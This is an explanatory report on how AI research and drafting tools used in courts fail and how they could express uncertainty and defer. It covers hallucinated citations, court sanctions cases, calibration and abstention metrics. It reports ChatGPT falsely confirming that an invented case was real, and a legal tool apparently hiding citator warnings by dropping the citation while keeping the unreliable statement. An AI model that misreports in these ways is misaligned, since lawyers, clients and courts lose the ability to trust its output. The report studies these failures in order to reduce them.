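# How AI Tools Used by Judges and Lawyers Should Express Uncertainty and Defer

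## Background: the tools, their users and the basic terms

Judges and lawyers use artificial intelligence to find relevant cases and statutes, summarise evidence, draft orders and briefs, and predict whether a defendant will return to court. These tools make mistakes, and many word wrong answers as firmly as right ones, so a lawyer reading about contract law cannot tell from the tone of a paragraph whether a case it cites exists. Besides making a tool more accurate, designers have to decide how it should express uncertainty and when it should leave a question to a person or document better placed to settle it.

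### Four kinds of tool

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) divides the AI used in courts into predictive systems, which look for patterns in past data, and generative systems, which compose new text. A generative system picks its words partly at random from a range of likely ones, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Three of the four kinds of tool in legal use are generative.

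The most familiar tool is the general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It takes a typed question, often with a document attached, and returns prose. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases". Their output is the most likely sequence of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. The same guidance adds that the models rely heavily on American and historic law. Many chatbots can now search the web for real documents before they answer, but the web is not a maintained law library.

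Legal research services, including the AI features of Westlaw and Lexis, use retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a document collection for the passages most relevant to the question. It then gives those passages and the question to a language model, which writes an answer based on the passages and cites them. The search may miss the controlling case, or the model may misdescribe a case that the search found. Some vendors nevertheless guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) assessed the leading services, and Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, reported from an earlier version of the study that the services still hallucinated.

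The third kind is the drafting and summarising assistant for a judge's chambers (the judge's office of clerks and staff). Its main input is the record of one case. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, describes a test of one in *Judging AI* (2025). After a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript, his chambers loaded the testimony, exhibits and briefs into a retrieval system called Merlin. When asked how kerbside voting works in Texas, Merlin returned a summary of several witnesses' testimony within seconds, with each statement linked to the supporting page. It did less well when Rodriguez, who had already published his own opinion, asked it to draft one on a single claim. Only two or three of the dozen pages it produced were relevant. Merlin, which had no connection to a legal database, applied the legal standard that the plaintiffs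 had proposed. Rodriguez reached the same standard himself, but he suspects that Merlin chose it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which is no reason to adopt their view of the law. The language model in that test is now several generations old.

Newer assistants handle more tasks. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys are trying Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They use it to research points of law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In nearby Riverside County, seven court attorneys use it mainly for research memos. The company told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results by May 2026.

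Statistical risk scores are the predictive kind of tool, and they are much simpler. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about an arrested person: age and eight details of current charges and past record. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the US pretrial-policy organisation APPR, explains the scoring. Each fact earns points based on how strongly it is associated with a given outcome. For missing a court date, four facts count: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and a missed hearing before that. The PSA converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. A second score covers new arrests, and a third calculation determines whether to raise a "violence flag". A locally written table turns the scores into recommended release conditions. According to *Triage Score* (2026), dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the result as a printout or file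 with the scores, the nine inputs, the events behind them and the recommendation.

Courts use similar instruments after conviction. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence on these tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the LSI-R, which is widely used in sentencing and probation, and a system that Pennsylvania's parole board has used. The Pennsylvania system is the only one they could find that relies on advanced machine learning; most of the others use older statistical formulas. A predictive model outputs a probability, say a 65% chance of reoffending, which someone must then convert into a category such as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that choosing the cut-off is a value judgment. A low cut-off labels more harmless people as dangerous, while a high one misses more of those who will reoffend. After the conversion, the judge sees a score such as "4 out of 6",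 but not the percentage or how uncertain it is.

### How far judges use them

The best figures on generative tools come from a survey of American federal judges that Rodriguez helped to write. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 of 1,738 serving judges, chosen at random to match the mix of court types, and 112 replied (22.3%). Over 60% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve named AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any. Specialist products were the most widely used, with 38.4% having used Westlaw's AI research features, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

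Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. Very few judges used AI for decisions, with 4.5% saying they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% (two judges) to "make decisions". The judges reported somewhat more use by their staff than by themselves, though several admitted they did not know what their staff did.

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points for their 112 replies, on a question where the judges split evenly. That margin covers only random sampling error, and is valid only if the 390 judges who did not reply resemble those who did. They may not, since enthusiasts may have been keener to reply, or users may have preferred not to disclose their use. About 69 of the 112 reported some use. If none of the judges who did not reply had ever used an AI tool, the true share in the full sample would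 be 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the headline of Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026), a news report on the survey, holds only if the judges who did not reply were not very different from the rest.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When judges were asked about tasks instead of named products, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the products, three of them weekly. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. It seems safe to conclude that by the end of 2025 a good number of federal judges had tried these tools, mostly for research, and that regular users were a minority of those who answered. The exact share for the whole federal bench is unknown, and the study didn't cover state judges,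 who are most of the judges in the United States.

Scattered evidence suggests that use has spread since. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, though they still use it less than the lawyers who appear before them. One magistrate judge had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. Roughly a dozen of the 51 California trial courts that answered CalMatters' records requests reported using AI products from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) notes that judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official system since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm its use in a reported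 decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluation of the case without it.

### The legal terms

An *authority* is a case, statute or rule that someone cites to support a legal proposition. When the authority is a case, the part that counts is its *holding*, which is what the court decided on a point of law, as opposed to what it said in passing. For example, a court might decide that a tenant who gave notice by email gave it "in writing", and remark that a text message would probably do as well. The holding is the point about email, and a later court is free to ignore the remark about text messages. Both appear in the same judgment in similar language, so a tool that only matches words can easily mistake one for the other.

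A *precedent* is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Lower courts in the same system must follow it, while courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The email case might therefore settle the matter in one state and carry little weight in another. A court with the power to do so can *overrule* a precedent by declaring in a later case that it is no longer the law. In 1942, the US Supreme Court held in *Betts v. Brady* that states need not provide a lawyer for every poor defendant facing a serious charge. In 1963, it overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright*. A tool that cites *Betts* as current law today is wrong even if its date and quotation are accurate, and the text of *Betts* would not reveal the error.

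For this reason lawyers check every case in a *citator*, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and shows whether the case is still good law. The standard American citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Lawyers also need to read a citator's warning, since a later court may have overruled the case on only one point.

### The terms for error and confidence

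A *hallucination* is AI output that invents an authority or a quotation, or that credits a real authority with support it does not give. (The Judiciary of England and Wales uses the word more loosely, for incorrect or misleading output in general.) One judge in the federal survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in it were fake. Fake cases are quick to expose because a search won't find them. Citing the email case as a holding about text messages is also a hallucination, but somebody has to read the judgment to catch it. Jaitley and colleagues write that giving specialist legal tools access to real cases helps prevent fake ones, but that errors in summarising a holding are harder to remove.

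*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use risk scores as an example. If a well-calibrated model gives each person in a group a 10% chance of reoffending, close to 10% of the group should reoffend. They also note that very few validation studies of risk-scoring instruments report calibration.

The same test works for a research tool. Suppose it answers ten questions about notice periods, each with 90% confidence, and gets six right when it should have got nine. Its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, so it is overconfident. Ten answers are a small sample, but bad luck is a poor explanation. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, the tool would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such sets. If the tool then answers ten more questions with 60% confidence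 and again gets six right, the gap for that group is zero. The average gap across the two equal groups, 15 points, is the *expected calibration error*.

Even a perfectly calibrated tool may not help a lawyer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a tool that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right six times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer would have no way to tell from the confidence figures which answers were wrong.

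*Abstention* means declining to answer, or reporting that no supporting authority was found. For example, a tool abstains if it is asked whether notice by text message is valid and replies that it found no case deciding the point. This reply is only about the search, so such a case may still exist outside the collection searched, or inside it in different words.

*Deference* means leaving a question to the person or source that should settle it. Lawyers also use the word in a different sense, for a court's respect for the decision of an agency or a lower court. If a lease requires notice "within a reasonable time" and notice came after eleven days, a tool can defer to the source text by quoting the clause instead of paraphrasing it, and to the judge by setting out the dates without saying whether eleven days was reasonable. A tool can defer even when it has little doubt, because the decision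 would still belong to the judge if the tool could predict it with high confidence.

The main hazard on the users' side is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. For example, a judge might sign a draft order without opening the cases it cites. A Los Angeles judge who spoke to CalMatters worried about a subtler form, in which courts take an AI tool's tentative ruling as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis".

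A tool that must choose between answering and abstaining can make two kinds of error. It can answer when no correct answer is available, for example by offering a case on text messages when the collection has none. The *wrong-commitment rate* is the share of these unanswerable questions that it answers. It can also abstain when a correct answer is available, for example by reporting that it found nothing when the email case was in the collection and on point. The *false-abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

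The two rates have different denominators, and a tool can get a perfect score on one by doing badly on the other. If 80 of 100 research questions can be answered from the collection, the false-abstention rate is the share of those 80 that the tool declines, and the wrong-commitment rate is the share of the other 20 that it answers. A tool that answers everything has a false-abstention rate of zero and a wrong-commitment rate of 100%. A tool that declines everything has the reverse and is useless. A wrong commitment can put a false citation before a court. After a false abstention, the lawyer loses time if she searches again by hand, and if she trusts the tool's response, she may drop an argument that the law supports.

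## Recorded and measured failures of legal AI tools

Evidence on how legal AI tools fail comes from courts and researchers. Courts describe bad citations when they catch them, which gives real examples but no error rate. Researchers measure an error rate by grading a tool's answers to prepared questions, but the rate applies only to those questions, and often to a product that the vendor has since replaced.

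### What the court records count

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, tracks decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 a year later. On 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

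The list also includes errors other than invented cases. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Charlotin does not add a case to his database on an opponent's accusation alone. He makes an exception for some decisions by judges, which he may include when AI use is alleged but unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

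Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the count can't be converted into an error rate. Suppose they prepare 100,000 in one year and courts catch bad citations in 500 of them. If they prepare 400,000 the next year and courts catch bad citations in 1,000, the count has doubled while the rate has halved. Judges may also be looking harder than in 2023, which would raise the count even if the tools and their users had not changed. The database is good evidence that the problem is common and persistent, but it can't show whether the tools are getting better or worse.

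The database also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, so it probably undercounts misread authorities more than invented ones.

### What the filings asserted, and what a tool should have said

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued an airline over an injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers, who had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, used ChatGPT to prepare their reply. It invented at least six decisions, with quotations and internal citations. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals ruling that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said yes. When the court demanded copies of the opinions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT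 had also written. As Charlotin records, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In early 2023, ChatGPT did not search a case-law database, so it should have replied to both the original request and the follow-up that it could not confirm that any such decision existed. It produced its "yes" by predicting likely words, just as it had produced the case, so the "yes" added no evidence that the case was real.

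Three years later, a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, found a much larger batch in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), which concerned three appeals arising from a dispute at a Tennessee town's fireworks show. The court found over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs, not counting typos and other sloppy citations. Some of the cases did not exist, others lacked the quoted words, and others did not discuss the point at issue. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the two lawyers must each pay $15,000, and together they must cover the other side's legal fees on appeal and double costs.

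*Whiting* is weaker evidence about AI than its citations suggest. The court ordered the lawyers to say whether they had used generative AI, but they called the order void and never answered, so the court made no finding. But its opinion repeats a California appeals court's useful observation that hallucinations are more likely when few or no authorities support what the user wants. If a lawyer asks for a case establishing a rule that no court has adopted, a tool should reply that it found no such case.

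The *Whiting* briefs also misstated the record. One argued that the trial judge had imposed sanctions on his own initiative and without warning, when the city had filed a motion asking for them. A tool with access to the court file should have pointed to that motion before anyone wrote an argument that assumed there was none.

*Mata* involved a general chatbot, but specialist products have since caused similar trouble. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, court-appointed lawyer Steven Howe was appealing a client's drug-trafficking sentence. His staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, which wrote a first draft of the main brief. Howe worked on that draft for six hours, then used the same process for the reply brief. The judges, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief*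 (2026), said they became suspicious because Howe had filed the main brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings. The quotations are easier to fix, because a drafting tool connected to a law library can compare each one with the opinion it supposedly comes from, and it should mark any that do not match. For each description of a holding, the tool should have shown the passage it was based on or indicated that it had none. The client suffered as well as the lawyer, Howe. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* records that the court appointed new counsel and restarted the briefing, and that Howe lost his fee and faced possible discipline.

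The most recent example is an order dated 2 October 2026 from the federal trial court for eastern New York in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. According to Demir, the writer of the filings at issue admitted relying on one of Westlaw's AI tools for propositions of law without checking them. A well-designed tool would have labelled those propositions as unconfirmed and linked each one to its source passage so that the writer could check it.

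Judges have made the same mistakes. In July 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew orders containing errors that came from AI tools, as both later explained in letters to Senator Charles Grassley. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. A defence lawyer then pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted words that the cited decisions did not contain. Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. The tool should have quoted only from opinions it had retrieved and declined to report the outcomes of other cases.

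Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted language that the statute did not contain. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to help with the draft. A tool has no reason to guess the names of parties or the words of a statute. It should have copied them from the complaint and the statute, and left a visible gap wherever it lacked the source.

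AI tools can also invent evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony that a lawyer put before the state's highest court. No legal database would expose that error, because testimony is in the trial transcript. Without the transcript, the only accurate reply was that the tool could not provide the officers' testimony.

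### Testing the research services

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues measured how often three retrieval-based products get things right, which court records don't show. They tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. They compared these with GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered many such products, used without search.

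The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not later select the ones that made the vendors' tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or time, such as questions about a point on which appeals courts disagree or a case that a later court had overruled. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Twenty-two contained a false premise. One of these was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

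Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer was *accurate* if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main points. It was *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. It was *incomplete* if the tool refused, gave an irrelevant response, or made correct statements without citing anything. A separate grader, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

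| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% | about half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a similar share of questions, but for different reasons. Practical Law's share was low largely because it gave few complete answers. About half of those were wrong or badly sourced, compared with about a fifth of the complete answers from Lexis. Practical Law's refusals did little to separate the questions it could answer from the ones it could not.

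The incomplete column combines refusals with correct answers that lacked a citation, so it is not a false-abstention rate. Some of Practical Law's refusals may also have been right, since its practice guides did not cover everything the researchers asked about. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so its results are little evidence of how often it would have declined without that instruction.

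The vendors objected to an earlier version of the study. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had asked Practical Law AI general legal questions, although the company had built it for a narrower purpose. The researchers did not yet have access to the Westlaw tool, which they tested later. Thomson Reuters also said AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said it had promised real, linked citations but had never promised that every answer would be perfect.

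Both replies are partly right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. A tool could be right on 90% of ordinary questions and 42% of theirs. But lawyers most need research help with difficult questions, so the lower figure matters more than the choice of questions might suggest. Magesh and colleagues also accept that LexisNexis's links led to real documents, as promised, but point out that the same would be true of a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question.

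### How a real citation goes wrong

In the study, Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender's receipt of the collateral counts as the return of part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. The tool also said a court had recognised players' rights in a virtual world, when the court was only describing what the company running that world had announced. Another answer said that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court has the power to do.

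The California case *Arturo D.* set a rule about searching cars for a driver's documents. Lexis+ AI described the rule as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real, current case on the right subject, and would have had to read it to learn that the answer was wrong.

Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved and assigned one or more likely causes to each hallucination. The most common cause for Lexis was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. For Westlaw it was faulty reasoning, which contributed to 61%, often when the tool had retrieved useful documents. A warning that the search had found little would therefore have flagged many of Lexis's errors but missed most of Westlaw's. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) notes that misstating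 a holding, or crediting a legal standard to the wrong authority, can change a legal analysis even when the tool has the right documents.

Magesh and colleagues noticed that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it wrote the answer first and added citations later, leaving out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, the tool responded to evidence that the statement was unreliable by removing the citation that would have let a lawyer find out. It should have removed the statement or displayed the flag.

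Lexis made a different error when asked what an employee must prove to show retaliation for taking medical leave. The appeals court covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama had recently settled the question. Lexis cited that decision but still answered that the question was unsettled, and set out two competing standards. The cases supporting the other standard were older rulings from lower courts. Unwarranted hedging like this can lead a lawyer to argue a point that the court has already decided.

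False premises caused less trouble than expected. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an earlier study of general chatbots, had found that they often accepted a user's mistaken view of the law, and that they hallucinated at least 58% of the time on questions about federal cases. In the later test, Lexis, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the premise. Practical Law usually refused to answer, but when a user wrongly supposed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, it did not correct the mistake and added false details.

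### Newer models

All of those products ran on models from 2024, and many people expected hallucination to fade as models improved. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested that expectation on eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (released in late 2025), each of which had been the default for free users. Each version received the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. The researchers checked the resulting citations, roughly 8,000 in all, against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free library of court opinions.

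About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to put down to chance. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fake only if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. They did not count real cases cited for something they do not say, so all three figures are minimums for the share of faulty citations.

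A rate of 6.57% is still much lower than 25%, but a brief contains many citations. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with ten would contain at least one fake about half the time. At 1.23%, the chance would be about 12%. Fakes probably cluster in some briefs, which would make the chance of a brief containing one somewhat lower in both cases.

Newer GPT models also cite more cases per document, and those cases are less well known. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, but the typical case in a GPT-4o document as few as 105 times. An obscure case may suit the argument better than a famous one, but a reader is less likely to know whether it exists.

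A different test had more favourable results. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared practising lawyers with ChatGPT and three specialist services (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on about 200 questions of American law. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was about as accurate as the specialist services but worse at citing suitable authority. Westlaw and Lexis did not take part.

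The Vals and Liu results are compatible because Vals put research questions to tools that could look things up, while Liu and colleagues asked for whole documents full of citations. A product can beat the average lawyer at answering research questions and still cite a fake case when it drafts a document. An overall score also doesn't separate wrong answers from those that openly say the tool found nothing, and the harm that the remaining quarter of answers can do depends on that difference.

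Liu and colleagues' figures don't cover GPT-6, OpenAI's newer model. In October 2026, Demir tested a small version, GPT-6 Luna, along with five other mostly low-cost language models. He gave them multiple-choice questions with the correct holding removed and "none of these" as an option. The six models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They ran at low reasoning settings, and stronger models may do better, but the results show that some models newer than GPT-4 still choose a holding when none of the listed holdings is correct.

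### Whether a second tool can catch the errors

An obvious remedy for these mistakes is to have another tool check the citations. Liu and colleagues built a test of such checkers from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was rare. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts by changing a reference, a case name, a page number, a quotation or a holding. They also added 300 AI-written descriptions of holdings, most of them wrong. The checkers could search a legal database and the web.

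GPT-5, working through up to 30 steps per excerpt, found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, an Anthropic product running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. In an ordinary brief with fewer errors than these excerpts, a larger share of either tool's flags would be false alarms.

Many false alarms occurred because a checker treated "not found" as "does not exist". The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, confirmed another 40 citations through other searches, and left 33 undecided. "Undecided" is the right verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. A checker that calls a real case fake could lead a lawyer to delete her best authority or accuse an opponent of inventing a real case.

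GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page breaks. CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law, so a checker that relies on it alone cannot be expected to catch an overruled precedent.

### Six errors and six warnings

A general notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every sentence a tool writes, so it does not help a lawyer decide which ones to check. A useful warning depends on the kind of error, and one document can contain several. In January 2026 the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a federal trial court, listed eight faulty uses of authority in a single motion, including cases that did not support the point they were cited for, cases from the wrong jurisdiction and inaccurate quotations.

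Liu and colleagues describe a litigant in Colorado who attributed a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a Supreme Court decision on that subject. The sentence does not appear in the decision. Checking that the case existed and was relevant would not have exposed the error.

The table gives a check and a warning for each type. The first four checks mostly involve looking something up, provided the tool has the full text and a citator. The last two require interpreting the passage or the question, and the tool may get those checks wrong too.

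| Error | Example | Check | Warning it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese*, in *Mata v. Avianca* | Look up the name, reference and court | No such case found in the collections searched, which the warning should name. Do not cite it unless you can find the opinion. |
| False quotation | The sentence attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | Compare the words with the opinion | These words are not in the opinion. The closest passage is shown here. |
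| Overruled case | *Arturo D.*, presented by Lexis+ AI as good law | Run a citator, then read the later case | A later case, *People v. Lopez*, overruled this one on the point you are citing it for. |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Cases cited in the Pennsylvania motion | Compare the deciding court with the court hearing the case | This decision does not bind your court. No binding authority found on the point. |
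| Real case misread | *Robers*, reported by Westlaw's tool as its opposite | Compare the claim with the court's own conclusion, leaving out the parties' arguments | The case exists, but the passage found does not support this statement. Read it before citing the case. |
| Accepted false premise | Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent | Check the assumption separately, before answering | The question assumes that she dissented. She joined the majority. |

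## What a legal tool can be unsure of, and who should settle it

Each error in the table above has a right answer, though finding it may take careful reading. Lawyers and judges also ask questions that no document settles, so a tool has to work out which kind it has been asked before it can respond well.

A legal tool can face four kinds of uncertainty. It may be unsure whether an authority exists and supports the claim, and should check the source. It may be unsure whether the authority is still good law in the court concerned, and should check a citator and the jurisdiction. The law itself may be unsettled, in which case the tool should set out the competing lines of authority and who has adopted each. Or the question may call for judgment, such as whether to believe a witness or how long a sentence should be, and the tool should leave it to the judge.

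### One query that raises all four

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave an AI model a car-accident case that can raise all four at once. Suppose a woman was badly hurt in Nebraska in a car her friend was driving. Both lived in Kansas. He then moved to South Dakota, and she sued him in federal court there. Her lawyer asks a research tool whether Kansas's $250,000 cap on damages for pain and suffering applies, and how much the judge will award.

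The tool first needs an authority on which state's law governs. It finds *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter*, a 1992 decision in which South Dakota's highest court applied South Dakota law to a passenger's fall from a bus in Missouri, largely because both sides were from South Dakota. Reading the opinion would settle whether the case exists and whether that description is fair, so the tool should open it and show the relevant passage.

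A citator is the right place to check whether the cap is still law. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down in 2019 for violating the right to a jury trial. A tool that relied on the lawyer's own papers could easily miss this. The experiment's materials reflect the law of 2017 and 2018, and when Posner and Saran gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked whether Kansas had a cap, the model answered yes every time. Posner and Saran wanted that answer because their experiment assumed the older law, but the same answer would mislead a lawyer who had uploaded an old file.

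The choice between the two states' laws is less certain. South Dakota's courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In *Chambers* and *Selle v. Pierce* (1993), the state's highest court applied the law of the state where both sides lived, which here is Kansas. The side opposing Kansas law can reply that the events in those cases were spread over several states, while this crash and its injuries happened in one. It can also cite *Peters*, in which a Hawaii court applied Hawaii law instead of the law of the parties' home state, partly because they had bought their insurance from a Hawaii car-rental agency. The tool should present both arguments and explain that decisions of South Dakota's highest court support the first, while the Hawaii decision does not bind South Dakota's courts.

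The order of these checks matters because Nebraska has no cap. If the 2019 decision covers this claim, the client avoids the cap under either state's law, and the unsettled question no longer affects the answer. A tool that skipped the citator might give her lawyer two unnecessary pages on South Dakota law.

How much the client's pain is worth is a judgment that no search can settle. In the experiment, a judge had already put the client's losses at $750,000, including $200,000 for loss of enjoyment of life. Another judge could hear the same witnesses and reach a different sum. The tool can collect the medical evidence and the awards in similar cases, but it should leave the figure to the judge.

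### What a percentage would mean

A stated confidence of 70% means something different for each kind of question. Nobody can test whether a tool is well calibrated unless its answers can be verified.

| Question | What "70%" would mean | What could prove it right |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist and support the claim? | 70% of claims like this one match their source | The source |
| Is it still good law in this court? | 70% of authorities like this one still apply | Later decisions and statutes, and the court's place in the hierarchy |
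| Which answer to an unsettled point is right? | Either a 70% chance that a particular court will adopt this answer, or 70% confidence that it is the better legal answer | A ruling tests the forecast. Lawyers have no agreed test for the better answer. |
| What should the judge decide? | At most, that 70% of judges would decide this way | Other judges' decisions test the forecast, but not what this judge should do |

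For the first two kinds, looking up the answer is better than giving a percentage. A lawyer who can open an opinion in a minute has little use for being told there is a 70% chance that it contains a quotation.

On an unsettled point, the two readings can give different answers. A lawyer may think an argument legally wrong and still expect the local court to accept it. If she is advising a client whether to settle, she wants the forecast. The tool has to name the court in that forecast, because a trial judge and a state supreme court may well rule differently. A judge wants to know which answer is better, since a forecast of her own ruling gives her no reason to rule that way.

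*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an experiment that measures the gap. It used an appeal against an international war crimes conviction that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a non-binding precedent either supported or undermined the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

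When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. Posner and Saran then asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold it, and it answered 18, or 72%. Only 40% of the real judges did. When the defendant was unsympathetic, all the real judges upheld the conviction, but the model again predicted 18. Across both versions, about 65% of the judges upheld it, so the forecast was not far off on average, but it did not change with how sympathetic the defendant was, which had swayed the judges. Each version had only about eight judges, so their percentages are rough.

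### Whether hard cases have a right answer

Confidence in "the better legal answer" assumes that there is one, and legal philosophers disagree about this. H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules are clear in central cases and uncertain at the edges. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) explains that, in his view, a judge has discretion at the edges and there is no "one uniquely correct answer" to find. Ronald Dworkin replied that judges must also apply principles, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and that even hard cases have right answers. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dworkin, Ronald (1931–2013)* (1998) calls that thesis "highly controversial".

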